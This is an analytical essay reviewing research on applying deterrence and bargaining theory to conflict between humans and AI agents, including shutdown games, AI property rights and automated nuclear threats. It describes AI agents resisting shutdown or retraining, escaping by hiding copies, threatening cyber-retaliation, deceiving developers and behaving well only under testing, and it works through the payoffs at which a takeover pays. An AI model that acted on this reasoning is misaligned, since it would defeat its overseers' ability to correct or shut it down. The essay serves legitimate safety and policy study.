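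Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AI systems to disagree widely about who would win a war between them. Developers measure AI systems with tests such as multiple-choice questions, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. The two sides would have no earlier wars with each other to learn from. Some human weapons, such as biological ones, might do nothing to a computer. He recognises that a war can be hard to predict without the two sides disagreeing about it, but he thinks they would analyse the evidence differently. He also expects many people to assume that AI systems could never be more than obedient tools, and so to treat human victory as certain.

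A deal can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI side has a 30% chance of winning this year and will have a 70% chance from next year on, and that whoever wins controls everything for ten years. If humans fight now, they can expect 56% of the total each year, or 5.6 years' worth. If they wait, the AI side can expect 56% a year from war from next year on and will demand at least that much, leaving humans at most 44%. Even if humans got everything in the first year, they would end up with about 5 years' worth, so they do better to attack now.

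A permanent split of 65% for humans and 35% for the AI side would suit both better than a war this year, but humans could not trust the AI side to keep to that split once it was stronger. Israel similarly bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a shift in power. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in AI capability would be especially dangerous, because gradual change gives the two sides a chance to renegotiate. He recommends capping increases in capability and measuring them better.

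His third concern is that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. He gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit their attacks and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits its attacks, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should then hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human armies have often limited their attacks without explicit agreement, by stopping at a river or refusing to use gas. Schelling called such obvious limits focal points. They tend to work when each side can answer a violation in kind, but AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory.

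Goldstein has a reasonable answer to the objection that AI systems could not act together as one side. They could pool money and vote online, and a war could resemble a guerrilla campaign within a country, with no AI government. His own account of growing AI power raises a more serious problem. He accepts that the model would not apply if AI became vastly stronger than humanity, just as people do not bargain with ants. If AI improves as suddenly as he fears, the two sides could be roughly equal for only a very short time. The model would then explain why humans might attack early, but it would explain little about how they could keep the peace for long.

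### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein describe the default relationship between humans and AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the other side gets 0. Attacking gains a side one point in either case, so both attack and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would have had at peace.

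Salib and Goldstein reject two apparently simple remedies. Laws that punish AI systems for bad behaviour would have little effect on systems that already expect to be shut down. A legal right not to be shut down arbitrarily would help only if the AI side believed that humans would keep respecting it as AI became more capable, and Salib and Goldstein see no way to make that promise credible. Such a right also makes one side better off only by making the other worse off, so in many cases it cannot remove the incentive to attack.

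They propose instead to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. For example, an AI system could then sell people a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use as it liked. Humans and AI systems could not credibly sign a contract not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But they could enforce millions of small contracts, each of which would make both sides a little better off.

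Suppose that peaceful trade adds 1 point a year to each side's payoff for ten years. Lasting peace is now worth 13, while a successful surprise attack is still worth 4. Attacking remains the best response to an attack, so war is still possible, but each side should stay peaceful if it thinks the other is more than 10% likely to do the same. The rights also make punishment possible, because an AI system with property and contracts can be fined or lose business. Complying is therefore no longer as bad for it as defeat.

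This result depends on trade being worth more than conquest. Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that humans would still have something to sell. Even if AI systems were better than people at everything, their time could be so valuable that they would still pay people to do the less important work. This is a good reason to expect some trade, but it doesn't show that the trade would be worth more to AI systems than the land, energy and factories that humans use. If a successful attack were worth 20 in the illustration, attacking would again be better for the AI than peace.

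Another weakness of the proposal is that it relies on courts. A company honours its contracts partly because the state can seize its assets, but an AI system strong enough to defeat humanity would not have to worry about that. The proposal therefore looks most useful while AI systems are strong enough to cause great harm but too weak to ignore the law. Salib and Goldstein also consider the danger that AI systems would use their earnings to become more powerful. They argue that wherever the rights made any difference, the expected effect would still be beneficial, but this again requires peace to remain the better option as AI grows stronger.

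### When an agent would fight to avoid shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers a single agent deciding whether to seize control from its operators. The agent earns one unit of reward for each step it keeps running. At each step, humans shut it down with probability p, and it values each future step at a fraction γ of the one before. Continuing to cooperate is therefore worth

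1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

At any point the agent can pay a cost, C, to take over, after which nobody can shut it down. Taking over is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth about 50, and taking over is worth 99 minus any reward lost beyond the turn it takes. The agent should take over if that further loss is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. For a less patient agent, with γ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, the limit is only about 3.7 steps' worth. If γ is 0.5, the agent would rather keep working than spend a turn securing its future, even if it faced a 50% chance of shutdown at each step and the takeover involved no further loss.

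Saklakov then adds a human who can trust the agent or shut it down. If the agent would lose nothing by taking over, Saklakov concludes that no peaceful equilibrium exists, because the human will expect a betrayal and shut the agent down first. The analysis leaves out the many responses short of shutdown, such as watching the agent more closely or giving it less access.

The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which fits poorly with a question about deterrence. If a takeover can instead fail and leave the agent with nothing, D is 0. With γ at 0.99, a 1% chance of shutdown and no other cost, W is 99 and S is about 50, so the agent's critical risk is about 49%. It would not try to take over if it thought its chance of success was below about 51%.

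Reducing the chance of shutdown during cooperation has an even larger effect. If humans shut the agent down with a probability of 0.1% per step instead of 1%, cooperating is worth about 91 and the agent's critical risk falls to about 8%. An operator could therefore deter the agent partly by using the off switch less, but would then be slower to remove an agent that had gone wrong.

Saklakov draws on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues to argue that an agent without special safeguards will almost always want to avoid shutdown. According to the theorem, in a large class of simplified environments, most of the goals an agent could have are easier to achieve if it keeps running. But "most" refers to goals drawn at random, and developers do not choose them that way. Saklakov's own example of the impatient agent also shows that an agent can prefer to keep running without being willing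 to fight shutdown.

### Retaliation and the right to retrain

An agent that runs only on its developer's computers has no second-strike capability, because the developer can delete it before it does anything. This makes it more vulnerable than Wohlstetter's ten bombers at ten known sites. An agent that expected deletion would have a reason to escape first, just as the owner of a vulnerable bomber fleet has a reason to strike first.

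An agent might protect itself by hiding copies on servers around the world, much as states hide missiles on submarines. To deter humans, the copies would need a way to retaliate, such as a cyberattack on power grids, and humans would need to know about it in advance. To deter the AI side, humans would need to be able to destroy something it cared about, even after suffering an attack. Data centres are the obvious candidate, but Goldstein points out that many may be inside human cities. He revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion of publishing "price lists" that state what each side would destroy in response to a given attack. For example, if the AI side destroyed a human city, humans might destroy a particular cluster of computers. This would deter only an AI side that valued those computers and could not move its work elsewhere.

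Humans would have good reason to avoid creating this balance even if they could. An agent with copies that nobody could delete would have less reason to act in a panic, but its developer could no longer correct a mistake in the agent's goals. The United States and the Soviet Union had to accept each other's submarines, but developers do not yet have to accept agents they cannot delete.

This also affects who is defending the status quo when an agent resists retraining. The developer has the law and established practice on its side, since it owns the model and has retrained it many times before. The agent, if it has goals of its own, would be trying to keep them. Each could describe the other as the challenger, much as India and Pakistan do over Kashmir.

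The agent may also have more at stake. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a company has a system that shares 40% of its goals and replaces it with one that shares 80%. The company gains a better product, while the old system loses any chance to pursue the goals the new one does not share. If resolve depended only on stakes, the agent might be the more resolved side.

The developer has an advantage because the agent has to make the dangerous first move. Retraining is routine for the developer, whereas the agent has to deceive someone or copy itself to another computer, and it may get caught. The developer loses this advantage if the agent escapes unnoticed, because humans would then have to find the copies and take back control, while the agent could simply wait. Preventing an escape is therefore more useful to a developer than threatening to punish one afterwards, and the same is true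 for a government guarding against a fait accompli.

Goldstein adds that a compromise over an off switch is unusually hard, because accepting the switch makes the agent weaker in every later dispute. Fearon gave the Golan Heights as an example of the same problem between states. Whoever held the high ground in 1967 would have had a military advantage afterwards, so any deal about the territory would also have affected each side's chances in the next war.

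### AI agents acting for states

When an AI agent acts for a government, how long the country holds out depends on the resolve of whoever can stop the crisis. Suppose a leader's critical risk is 10% and the agent's is 30%. The country will back down at 10% if the leader has to approve each step, but at 30% if the leader has permanently handed over control. An opponent with a critical risk of 18% would outlast the leader but give way before the agent. Delegating control brings little advantage if the opponent still expects the leader to intervene at 10%.

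Two AI agents might in principle settle disputes more easily than governments do, because they could reveal their resolve by letting each other inspect their code and instructions. But a government would be tempted to show its opponent a tougher agent than the one it was using. Inspection also wouldn't show when a leader would step in. And two governments that reached an agreement through today's agents might not keep to it after one of them acquired a better model.

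Speed creates a different danger. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear that military AI could produce "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons escalate a clash before anyone intends it. Nalebuff found that a crisis is no more dangerous when risk builds up faster, but this result assumes that both sides can quit as soon as they want to. If the risk rises by one percentage point a minute and a leader needs fifteen minutes to understand the situation and call off the agents, a leader who wants to stop at 10% will stop at 25%.

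*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame about a conventional conflict with autonomous weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, which resembles Schelling's tactic of giving up some control. RAND suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. This would make sense if crewed forces work as a trip-wire, because an attack that destroys only machines creates less pressure to respond. However, RAND found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment.

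RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. An agent that misses such a signal may keep fighting an opponent that is trying to back down. RAND called its report exploratory, and a wargame can show that something might happen but not how often. The report also predates the language models that now write diplomatic messages in simulated crises, so RAND's view of what machines can understand may be out of date.

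*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether people are more likely to believe a nuclear threat when a computer would carry it out. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. Some participants read that President Putin would decide whether to respond with a nuclear weapon, and others read that an AI system would launch one automatically. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, so participants had no reason to wonder whether Russia was bluffing about the system itself.

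| Participants | Effect of automation on belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Effect of automation on willingness to defy Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public | about 12 percentage points higher | lower |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, with milder wording | higher | no clear difference |
| 117 British members of parliament | no clear difference | about 9 percentage points lower |

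The members of parliament put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at about 39% in both versions, but they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. With only 117 participants and a different pattern in each study, the results support at most a modest advantage for automated threats.

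Such threats can also help a challenger. In the scenario, Russia has already carried out a fait accompli in Estonia and uses the automated threat to discourage a counterattack. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that one could call this deterrence, because Russia wants NATO not to act, or compellence, because it wants NATO to abandon its promise to defend Estonia. A state could seize territory, switch on such a system and then present itself as the defender.

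An automated threat works by removing the chance that a person will reconsider at the last moment. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors. An automatic launch system would have had no officer to make that judgment. Even Dead Hand, a semi-automatic system that the Soviet Union built, left the launch decision to a person. If it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a junior officer in a bunker.

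In the first experiment, members of the public thought an accidental launch was over 13 percentage points more likely with automation, while the members of parliament saw no clear difference. An opponent's fear of an accident can strengthen a brinkmanship threat, but it may also give the opponent a reason to attack the launch system, since no assurance can protect the opponent from an accidental launch.

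### Deterring an agent or changing what it wants

The argument for applying deterrence theory to AI agents is that the theory assumes little about them. The critical-risk formula requires only that an agent prefer some outcomes to others and take account of how likely they are. The agent need not fear death or have a sense of honour. Some models do respond to the conditions they face, as GPT-5.2 did to deadlines in Payne's games. Powell's conditions for brinkmanship could also apply, since an agent might well see shutdown as worse than conceding and still take actions that make shutdown more likely.

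Threats may fail to deter an AI agent because current models behave inconsistently, which makes it hard for an opponent to push an agent just past its critical risk. Threats are also much less effective if the agent can copy itself or does not mind being switched off. And a human who misreads what an agent wants could threaten the wrong thing, or make the agent believe that it will be destroyed whatever it does. These problems are serious but do not rule out deterrence, so an operator should test how a particular agent responds to threats and promises before relying on either.

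Developers can also train an agent to want something else, an option the United States did not have with Soviet leaders. Saklakov proves that an agent will never try to take over if its preferences include a large enough penalty for doing so. With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, a penalty of 50 would be enough in the model. The result is true almost by definition, because Saklakov represents a safe agent as one whose preferences attach an extremely large penalty to a takeover. It does not show how to train such an agent or how to tell whether the training has worked.

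Saklakov notes that even a perfectly safe agent could end up in a conflict if its operators wrongly believed it was about to betray them. Proving that a complex agent has the right preferences may take more computation than is practical, because the general problem of predicting what such an agent would do gets harder very quickly as the number of situations it could face grows. Operators would then have to rely on tests, and an agent might behave well because it recognised that it was being tested.

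Until those tests are much better, a developer has reason both to train an agent to accept shutdown and to make sure it would gain little by resisting if the training failed. Limiting its access, watching for copies and keeping promises about how it will be treated would help with the second. Training cannot replace deterrence when the agent belongs to someone else. A government does not control how another state's agents are trained, so it may have to deter them, or the people who can still call them off.
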